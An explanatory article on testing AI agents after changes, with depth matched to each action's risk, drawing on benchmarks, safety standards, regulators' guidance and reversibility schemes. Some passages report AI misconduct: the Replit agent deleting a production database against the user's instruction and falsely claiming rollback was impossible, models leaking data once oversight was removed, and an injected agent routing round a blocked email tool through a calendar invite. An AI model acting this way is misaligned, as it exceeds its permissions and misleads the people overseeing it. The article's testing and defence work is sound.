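# Risk-tiered regression testing for AI agents

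## What is a regression test for an AI agent?

Regression testing means rerunning tests after a software change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools and act over several steps, for example to search a database, edit a file or issue a refund. When developers move an agent to a newer model, reword its instructions or alter one of its tools, the agent may improve at most of its work but get worse at some of it. A regression is a loss of quality or safety in something an earlier version of the agent did acceptably.

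In risk-tiered regression testing, developers sort an agent's actions into risk tiers by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo, and they test the higher tiers in more depth than the lower ones. For an airline's agent, they might run a few light tests on looking up departure times and many strict ones on cancelling bookings. Most of the writing on how to do this for agents is recent, and much of it recommends practices without measuring them.

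The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's instructions, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A regression can come from either. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes that call for a rerun: a different underlying model, edited prompts, new text-generation settings, and changes to the ordinary code around the model, to external tools or to the filters on inputs and outputs.

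### One test from start to finish

τ-bench is a public benchmark that simulates customer service at an airline and at an online shop. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reproduce one of its airline tasks. A customer wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving after 11 in the morning, with three checked bags and no travel insurance. That request is the core of a scenario, meaning one test case with a starting state, a task and criteria for success. The starting state here is a database of flights, fares and passengers, along with the policy rules that the agent must follow. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the tool interfaces and the initial environment as part of a test's input. For regression testing this has a practical consequence: developers have to restore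 the same database before every attempt, or the old version and the new one face different tests.

Each attempt by the agent at the scenario is a run. During the run, a second language model plays the customer. The agent asks for missing details, queries the database for suitable flights, proposes one, waits for confirmation and calls the booking tool. The transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the complete record of the run: the messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. The run also leaves the environment in a final state, which here is a database with or without a new reservation.

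A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, then judges the run. In Anthropic's flight-booking example, the transcript may end with a message that the flight has been booked, but the outcome, which the grader should check, is whether a reservation exists in the database. The message may be wrong because the booking tool returned an error that the model overlooked, or because the agent booked 21 May instead of the requested date. In τ-bench, as Rabanser and colleagues describe it, the grader compares the final database with a target state, and the run succeeds only if they match. A grader that read only the closing message could miss a regression, because a newer model may write a more convincing confirmation while making fewer correct bookings.

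A test that checks only the final state can still miss failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a reference number. The caller is the account holder, so the database ends up correct, but someone who guessed a reference number could pass as the account holder in the same way. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory.

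Test designers therefore combine graders. In an illustrative refund test from Anthropic, code checks the final state for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also checks the transcript for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation message, and sets a limit of ten turns. A model then uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed empathy. Code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject valid solutions its writer did not foresee. A model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary between gradings and someone has to calibrate them against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are too slow and expensive for every rerun.

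A faulty grader can also produce something that looks like a regression. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy in a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and reached a better solution for the customer than the task's writers had planned. The test marked this as a failure. In a regression suite, the set of scenarios that developers rerun after a change, that result would have made the better model look worse. Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. As one precaution, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each scenario and confirming that it passes every grader, which at least proves that a correct agent can pass.

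### Capability tests and regression tests

A regression test measures whether an agent still handles the tasks it used to handle, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. A capability test measures what an agent can do. Anthropic advises that a capability test start with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and developers have something to improve.

A hard scenario often becomes a regression test. At first the agent fails it most of the time, and developers improve the prompt, the tools or the model until the agent almost always passes. The scenario then no longer measures progress, so it can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, to the regression suite, which the team runs continuously to catch any decline in performance. Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and turning bugs that users report into further test cases. According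 to Anthropic's guide, Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs separate suites for measuring quality and catching regressions.

Benchmarks and regression suites need opposite pass rates. El Filali and Bedar cite the benchmark designer Ofir Press, who considers a benchmark already obsolete if the top model scores 80% at launch and thinks a good one should start between 0.1% and 10%. Scores that low would make a regression suite nearly useless, because a failure suggests that a change broke something only if the scenario usually passed before. If a scenario passed half the time under the old version, one failure after a change is no more informative than a coin toss, but if it passed 99 times in 100, one failure is worth investigating.

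A single failed scenario deserves no more than a look. If a suite has 200 scenarios and each has a 99% chance of passing on a single run, an unchanged agent will fail two per round on average, and only about 13% of rounds will have no failures. A single failing test reliably indicates a fault in conventional software, but Muse and colleagues argue that this does not hold for systems containing a language model, because a new version can be more accurate overall and still miss cases that the old one got right. The average over a whole suite is too coarse because it hides which behaviour got worse. Muse and colleagues propose judging groups of related scenarios together.

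However the tests are grouped, developers compare the new version's results with a baseline, the recorded results of the old version. El Filali and Bedar also emphasize this comparison. If a small model drops 20 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after its developers refresh the training data, the drop matters regardless of the score itself. How many runs are needed for a sound verdict is a separate statistical question.

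### Why the same input gives different runs

Software testers call a test flaky when it passes one time and fails the next on unchanged code. Huo and colleagues liken agent tests to flaky tests, except that much of the flakiness comes from the agent itself. This flakiness has several sources, and setting the temperature to zero, as developers usually do, removes only the randomness from sampling.

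Sampling is the random selection of each token (a word or part of a word) as a language model generates text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one; at zero, it always picks the most likely. Sampling matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because one different token early in a run can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call affects every later step.

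Even without the random draw, the computation on the provider's servers can come out differently from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that any remaining variation would have other causes, and they list three. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can change its sum. A machine that kept three significant digits would compute 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4 in turn, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Servers also process many customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the chips do not always schedule the parts of a large calculation in the same order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can swap the ranking of two candidate tokens that are almost tied.

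Many current models cannot be run at temperature zero. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, so Rabanser and colleagues left these at the providers' defaults. The variation measured in those models may therefore include ordinary sampling. Even where zero is available, an agent may need a higher temperature to do its best work, and the researchers concede that their tests may then overestimate how reliable it can be. A regression suite is most informative when it runs at the settings the agent will have in real use.

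The data behind the tools can also change. GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, gives the agent access to the live web, where pages and search results may differ between runs. τ-bench avoids this by using an isolated simulation, but a language model plays the customer, and its replies can vary. The verdicts of a model used as a grader can also vary. Frozen data and simulated tools make runs easier to compare, but they test the agent in an environment that doesn't change.

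Finally, the provider may change the model behind an unchanged name. This became a concern in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou examined it in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT monthly and daily with questions from 21 language benchmarks, whereas earlier work had compared a few fixed versions. The study assumed that provider updates were the cause of the changes. It listed budgets, engineering constraints and legal pressure as possible reasons for the updates, but did not try to establish which applied. The 2023 work cannot show how often providers make unannounced changes today. Whatever the frequency, the practical defence is for developers to rerun the suite on a schedule, even when they have changed nothing themselves.

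### Counting successes over several runs

Because runs differ, a single pass or fail is a poor description of how an agent handles a scenario. Two measures summarise several runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If every run has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
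- pass^k = p^k

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs. The chance that all three of three runs succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The gap widens over ten runs, where pass^10 is below 6% and pass@10 is above 99.99%. An agent needs a success rate of about 99% per run to have about a 90% chance of succeeding in all ten.

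The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who asks for several versions of a patch and keeps the one that passes the tests loses little when the others fail, so pass@k is a suitable measure. But if an agent sends a customer's refund to the wrong account, it doesn't help the customer that a second run would have got it right. For actions with lasting effects, pass^k is the relevant measure, because reporting pass@k would hide the failures the team is looking for.

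The formulas apply to one scenario at a time, and suite averages can mislead. Suppose two agents both succeed in 75% of runs across a suite. Agent A has a 75% chance of passing each scenario, so its pass^3 is 42%. Agent B always passes three quarters of the scenarios and always fails the rest, so its pass^3 is 75%. Agent B is much easier to test and deploy, because its developers can find the failing scenarios and block the actions involved. If Agent B fails a scenario after a change that it always passed before, that is strong evidence of a regression, whereas Agent A fails about a quarter of its runs on every scenario even when nothing has changed.

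### How much current agents vary

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this kind of difference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have sound answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. To measure outcome consistency, they computed (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the results over tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

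Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 79.5% on accuracy and 0.829 on outcome consistency. By the published formula, that consistency score means the five runs did not all end the same way on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. The older GPT-5.2 scored 60.3% and 0.795 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Accuracy rose by about 19 points, while consistency rose by only 0.034. This is one pair of models on a small set of tasks, but it fits the study's finding that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy.

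Scores are lower on GAIA's open-ended questions. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists twelve agents with outcome consistency between 0.52 and 0.72. The final study covers 15 models, so this shorter list may predate a correction the researchers made to the consistency calculation after an early preprint. The agent with the highest consistency, 0.72, got only 20% of its answers right, which means it failed consistently. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

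Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggests this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Developers who upgrade to a more capable model may therefore get a higher pass rate but noisier regression test results.

Agents also varied in how they reached a result, choosing similar types of action from run to run but performing them in different orders. A grader that requires one fixed sequence of tool calls will therefore fail some runs that did the job properly. This is another reason to check the final state, and to check order only where it matters, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening the account. Token use and computing effort also varied widely, especially on GAIA, so a single run is weak evidence that a new version costs more or less to run than the old one.

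These measurements come from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness, and another harness could produce a different profile. They also come from repeating identical instructions, while real users phrase the same request in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately by rewriting each instruction five times without changing its meaning. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks themselves, because an airline request leads to a small set of valid tool calls however the customer words it, whereas a misread web question can send the agent off on a different search.

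## Why should test depth depend on consequences?

Repeating every scenario many times takes time and money, so developers have to choose which scenarios get extra runs. The expected harm from one kind of action is the number of times the agent takes it, multiplied by its failure rate and by the harm each failure does. Failure rates may differ tenfold between actions, but the harm from one failure can differ by a factor of thousands, which is the main reason to concentrate extra runs on the actions whose failures would do the most harm.

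A hypothetical airline agent handles 20,000 requests a week. Of these, 19,000 are questions about legroom, where a wrong answer causes a customer $1 worth of annoyance, and 1,000 are cancellations, where a mistake costs $500. The old version gets 1% of each wrong. The new version gets 0.5% of the legroom questions and 5% of the cancellations wrong.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about legroom | 190 | 95 |
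| Wrong cancellations | 10 | 50 |
| Overall success rate | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Weekly cost of mistakes | $5,190 | $25,095 |

The average rises even though the cost of mistakes nearly quintuples. A test suite that copies the mix of real requests could easily miss this. Only 50 of 1,000 runs would be cancellations, and the new version would have a 28% chance of failing no more than one of them, as the old version usually would. If developers used half the runs for cancellations, they could expect about 25 failures from the new version and 5 from the old, and would still have 500 runs for legroom requests.

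Weighting scores by consequence helps, but enough small gains can still outweigh one disaster. Developers can prevent this by setting a floor, a condition the new version must meet whatever its average score. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) build floors into a proposed standard record of what a bank's agent may do and what evidence supports it. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank cannot issue the record, even when average performance is high. They also recommend inexpensive basic coverage of every agent and more expensive checks where the consequences are greater. The paper is a working draft from September 2026 that recommends this approach but does not measure its effect.

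Sorting actions by consequence can understate the risk of an action that feeds another. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a supply-chain agent that hallucinates an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock. Here, the amount the company spends depends on a stock lookup that looks harmless by itself. Developers should therefore test a lookup as strictly as the most serious action that relies on it.

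### How aviation, industry and carmakers set the level

Safety engineers have matched effort to consequences for decades. In civil aviation, the main standard for onboard software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft, and that effect determines the software's level. Each level has a list of things the developers must demonstrate, called objectives, such as that their tests cover every requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

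| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | How much of the code tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
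| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much higher workload | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

To illustrate the last column, suppose a program applies the brakes if the wheels are on the ground and the speed is below a limit. At level C, one test in which both conditions hold is enough to execute the braking instruction. Level B adds a test in which the program decides not to brake. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the speed below the limit. Together these show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven such tests.

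Level A, the strictest level in the standard, has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires an independent checker for 30 objectives instead of 18. Independent checking is worth copying for agents, because the same team often writes the prompt, the scenarios and the graders, and can carry one misunderstanding into all of them. The standard's code coverage measures transfer less well, because most of an agent's decisions come from a model's weights, not from conditions that a tester can list.

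When two programs share a computer, aviation engineers have to hold both to the higher level unless they can show that a fault in one cannot disturb the other. An agent is hard to divide in this way, since one model usually chooses both the harmless actions and the dangerous ones. Developers can separate the two only in the surrounding software, for example by withholding permission to delete records.

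IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. Engineers estimate how much the system has to reduce the risk, then assign the system a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Unlike DO-178C, the standard sets a target failure rate for each level. For a system that rarely has to act, the SIL 1 target is between one failure in every 10 times it is needed and one in every 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the SIL 4 target is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. At higher levels, the standard recommends more software techniques and requires a more independent assessor. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 system, but a SIL 4 system requires an independent organisation.

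ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: severity (S1 to S3), or how badly people could be hurt; exposure (E1 to E4), or how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous; and controllability (C1 to C3), or how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the ratings into a level from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers often add the three numbers instead, which gives the same result. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. A failure that could kill (S3), in a common driving situation (E4), with little chance of avoiding the crash (C3), is level D. If almost every driver could avoid the crash (C1), the total falls to 8 and the level to B. At level D, the assessor must be independent of the department that built the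 system, including its management and its authority to release the product.

An agent's developers could use the same three factors, with exposure meaning how often the agent takes an action and controllability meaning the chance that someone stops or undoes a mistake in time. However, the scheme can give a very harmful action a low level because the agent rarely takes it. A command that deletes a customer database might score 3 for severity and 3 for controllability, but if the agent hardly ever uses it, it scores 1 for exposure and ends up at level A, the lightest.

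### Does a stricter process mean fewer failures?

The main criticism of integrity levels is that a team can complete every step a standard prescribes for its top level and still ship software with a fatal fault. This applies most directly to IEC 61508, which sets numerical targets alongside lists of techniques. Following the SIL 4 list doesn't demonstrate that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council committee, similarly argues that developers should make explicit claims about what a system will do and support them with evidence about that system, because a good process is not enough by itself.

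Defenders can reply that a level was never supposed to be a measurement, and DO-178C itself warns engineers against treating a software level as a failure rate. In *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby gave another reason to value the process, which is that careful checking makes software more likely to have no serious faults at all. Only software with such a fault can fail because of one, so the chance of failure is the chance that a fault exists multiplied by the chance that faulty software fails. If checking leaves a one in 1,000 chance of a fault, and faulty software would fail once in a million hours, the chance of failure is one in a billion per hour. Defenders also point to the good safety record of airliners, although pilots, backup systems and maintenance contribute to it too.

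Rushby's argument is persuasive for a small, fixed program but weak for an agent. It depends on a realistic chance that the software has no relevant faults. Developers already know that an agent has such faults if it sometimes fails a task it can do, as most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested did. A thorough process is still useful for agents because it catches mistakes in prompts, tools and graders. But for an agent's most dangerous actions, developers also need measured results, and there are limits to how low a failure rate they can prove by testing.

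Tiering also fails when engineers choose the wrong tier. Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Developers would make the equivalent mistake if they put an agent's payments in a light tier because an employee approves each one, without checking whether the employee ever catches a wrong payment. IMDA recommends monitoring how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, which would give developers some evidence of whether the reviewers catch errors.

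### What official guidance asks of agents

Singapore has one of the most detailed official frameworks for agents. It is voluntary, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* notes of the first version, from January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework separates factors that affect the impact of a failure, including reversibility and the scope of the agent's actions, from those that affect its likelihood. On scope, it contrasts an agent that can only read a database with one that can also write to it, and an agent with a few fixed tools with one that can operate any program on a computer. On reversibility, it compares an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation. An action may also be hard to reverse because it creates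 obligations, as a sale or a contract does.

IMDA recommends that organisations test before deployment whether an agent completes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. It also recommends testing whole workflows in realistic environments and repeating the tests, looking especially for rare, high-impact behaviour. But the chapter on testing gives no number of runs, pass rate or test schedule for each level of risk. An organisation that follows it would know that payments deserve more attention than meeting summaries, but would have to decide for itself how much more.

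The company examples in the framework leave the same gap. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT tickets into three tiers by severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically review each step. Its agent resolves password resets alone, needs an engineer's approval to correct data mappings and never touches production deployments. These tiers determine how much the agent may do, but IMDA's account doesn't include a matching test plan. The example of City Developments Limited, a property company, is closer to testing by consequence. The company had identified data leakage as a key risk of its internal agent, and Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, used seven user accounts across four business domains to test whether indirect questions could extract information that the account wasn't authorized to access.

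IMDA also wants organisations to review changes according to risk. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Classing prompt refinements as minor is questionable, because IMDA itself warns that small modifications to a complex system can have large effects. For example, a one-line change to a prompt may alter when an agent issues refunds.

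In the United States, the question has come up most concretely in banking. Supervisors have long expected banks to practice model risk management, which means validating and monitoring quantitative models such as those that score loan applicants. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this practice with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) explained, they are novel and changing rapidly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties of risk management and governance still apply to their agents. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and colleagues argue that the exclusion has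 made it harder for regulators and banks to discuss the risks of agents in common terms.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own bank examiners. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. Under the framework, a bank's controls could be stronger when the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse are greater, however simple the technology. The OCC notes, for example, that a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 remains unchanged, and its principles still apply only to other kinds of model.

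The framework also contains four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 1 is the most critical and Tier 4 the least, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Dayos uses the reverse order, so a tier number is ambiguous without its definition. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors examiners may consider and notes that riskier uses may warrant more rigorous testing. But the OCC assigns no fixed controls to any tier, creates no new requirements, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

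Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) draws from the framework the point that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary between runs, or when a model update, a prompt edit or a change to a supplier's component alters its behaviour. This may be the most relevant point for regression testing.

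## How can an agent's actions be ranked by reversibility and impact?

Under official guidance, developers should weigh reversibility and impact, but they have to work out for themselves how to rank a particular action. For example, a hypothetical customer-service agent at an online shop might draft replies for an employee to edit and send, grant store credit of up to $20 that the shop can withdraw within a day, send bank refunds of up to $500, and delete customer accounts. Drafting is clearly the least dangerous, but the order of the other three depends on details such as whether the shop keeps backups and how soon anyone notices a mistake.

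Four schemes from 2026 can help, although researchers built each for a different purpose: describing banks' agents, testing models' caution, grading the damage from attacks, and blocking risky tool calls.

### Sorting actions by type

The simplest approach is to give every type of action a fixed rank. Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes of action in the Agent Reliability Profile, their draft standard record for agents at banks.

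| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a customer's transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email for an employee to send | Full |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest which cases to escalate | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to a case | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
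| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within limits | Make a trade that the bank can still cancel | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | None |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | None, and the filing has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | None, and it adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create a sub-agent or give another agent credentials | Adds to other risks |

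The order doesn't follow reversibility exactly. A message to a customer is harder to take back than a trade inside its cancellation window, but the trade ranks higher. The top two classes rank highest because they expand what the agent, or someone else, can do next. An administrator can usually reset a permission in seconds, but somebody may already have used it.

A list like this is easy to apply, and it matches the permissions that a bank already manages. An auditor can compare the classes an agent is supposed to use with its actual access. The draft requires a list of both permitted and prohibited classes. In one example, an agent that reviews possible financial crime may read, analyse, draft and recommend, but may not close a case or contact a customer.

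The classes don't account for an action's size, so a $5 refund and a $5 million wire transfer are both A9. Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of the data, the effect on customers and markets, and the range of people affected as separate "modifiers", but give no formula for combining them with the class. Some actions could also fit more than one class. Deleting a shop account could count as an internal commitment (A6) or a change of access (A11), which are five places apart on the list. A developer can use the list for a first sort, but then needs to find out how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could repair it.

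### When does a later action undo an earlier one?

If an agent wrongly cancels a customer's flight, the customer may get the same seat back, but under a new reservation number and perhaps at a higher price. The new booking compensates for the cancellation but does not undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into rules that software can check before an agent acts. For each tool that changes something, a human curator records which of five relations apply. Each relation has a score from 0 to 1, and w denotes the curator's confidence in the rule.

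| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Removing a label that the agent added to an order | w |
| Undo under a condition | Changing the bags on a reservation that still exists | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Rebooking a flight and paying the price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible use | Using up a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External effect | Sending an email | 0 |

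Suppose a curator is 95% confident that rebooking makes up for a cancellation and sets the loss at 0.1. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.80, so the agent may go ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score drops to 0.76 and the software blocks the call. If the agent proposes several actions together, the software uses the lowest score.

The relations are more useful for ranking than the numbers. A score of 0.81 could mean an exact undo that the curator is unsure about, or a near-certain undo that loses almost a fifth of the value. Using the lowest score also ignores accumulated losses, because ten actions that each lose 10% get the same score as one.

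Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. Five of the six models did worse on retail tasks, where the software often blocked returns and exchanges. Some of these requests may have been legitimate, which the researchers consider a plausible reason for the losses.

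These results don't establish that the ranking prevented harm, because nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless. In a separate experiment with one model on airline tasks, the researchers removed every rule that allowed an undo, so the software blocked nearly all changes. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules, so the improvement may come from doing less. Overcaution matters less in a regression suite. If refunds are ranked as irreversible, a shop that blocks every irreversible action can't send them, while developers testing an agent run some extra tests.

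An action that can be undone only for a limited time is harder to rank. POLAR checks the condition for undoing an action when the agent is about to act, but the shop has to discover the mistake while that condition still holds. Suppose the shop can withdraw store credit within 24 hours of issuing it. If employees review credits once a week and mistakes occur evenly through the week, they will catch only one in seven in time. Even a daily review is too late if the customer spends the credit within minutes. The shop should treat the credit as reversible only if it doesn't release it until someone has checked it.

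An undo may also restore the data without repairing the harm. Suppose an agent shares a private file with the wrong customer and then withdraws access. The file's settings are back to what they were, so a curator who looked only at the database might record an exact inverse, even though the customer may have read the file. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of reversibility that covers real-world consequences as well as data. By that definition, publishing confidential information is irreversible even if someone later deletes the post. Developers can avoid the curator's error by listing each effect of an action separately and ranking the action by the effect that is hardest to reverse.

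Reversibility also varies between systems. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) classes adding text to a file as irreversible because the simulated drive in its experiment keeps no earlier versions. On a drive that keeps them, the same action would be reversible. A developer who uses another company's ranking may therefore also adopt its assumptions about backups.

### What happened at Replit

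In July 2025, an agent got the state of its own backups wrong. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin claimed that the agent deleted the production database (the one in live use) even though he had told it not to change any code without permission.

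In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the restoration and blamed the agent's claim on "hallucination". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reversed database changes.

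The guide alone would have been weak evidence, however, because it described the rollback as covering the user's development environment, which left it unclear whether live data was included. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company had begun separating development databases from production ones automatically. Fortune (2025) also lists improvements to the rollback system and plans for a mode in which users can discuss changes without risking their code.

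Here the agent exaggerated the damage, which could have led Lemkin to abandon recoverable data. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly treats data as backed up has less reason to avoid deleting it. One incident can't show how common either mistake is, but it suggests that before developers rank a deletion as reversible, someone should restore the data in a rehearsal and record how long it took and what was missing. Even a successful restoration can leave customers without service for hours and lose whatever they entered after the last backup.

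### How much harm, and to whom?

Two equally irreversible actions can differ greatly in impact. Shang and colleagues separate reversibility from five other factors. Harm intensity is how bad the direct result is; for example, a leaked password is worse than a scheduling error. Scale is the number of people, files or systems the action affects. Target susceptibility is how vulnerable the affected person or thing is, and system dependency is how much else relies on it. Oversight is the chance for someone to stop the action before it takes effect.

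Separating these factors helps developers identify what makes an action dangerous. For example, sending a leaked password to a thousand people instead of one increases the scale but not the harm intensity. The factors can overlap, though, and reviewers of early AURA-Eval scenarios found that changing one sometimes changed another.

The researchers used the factors to test whether models adjust to risk. They took 157 records of agents at work, cut each off at a critical decision, altered one factor at a time and asked 20 models for the next step. Further variations brought the total to 1,249 test items. In about half, the agent could safely do what the user wanted. In the rest, the safe response was to ask, warn, refuse or suggest something else. Leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way to do the task existed, and in 27%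 to 40% when none did.

Oversight had a particularly large effect. Removing the chance of review before an action took effect made 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe, compared with 14 of 78 when the scale was increased. In one scenario, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent the same data once the user had authorised sharing in advance and become unavailable. Developers should therefore rank an action higher when nobody checks it first, because there is no review to stop mistakes and the agent itself may become less careful.

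AURA-Eval has limits as evidence for a ranking. It measures how models react to the six factors, not how well those factors predict damage in real use. The test also ends after one step. A panel of models graded the responses, and its safety verdict matched the human one in 66 of 84 cases in a validation sample.

Owiredu-Ashley instead grades the harm an agent has already done. His scale runs from 0 to 6:

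- Level 0: no harmful effect.
- Level 1: the agent tried something harmful, but a control blocked it.
- Level 2: a reversible action that affected only the user.
- Level 3: an irreversible action that affected only the user.
- Level 4: an effect on another person, an outside address or shared data.
- Level 5: an expansion of someone's access or privileges.
- Level 6: a series of completed harmful actions, each more severe than the last.

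He applied the scale to 410 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated emails, calendars and files. Attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. One defence, which took dangerous tools away from GPT-4o mini, cut successful attacks from 40% to zero by the benchmark's count. However, one of the 55 defended runs contained a level 4 failure on the scale. The agent couldn't send an email to the attacker, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event.

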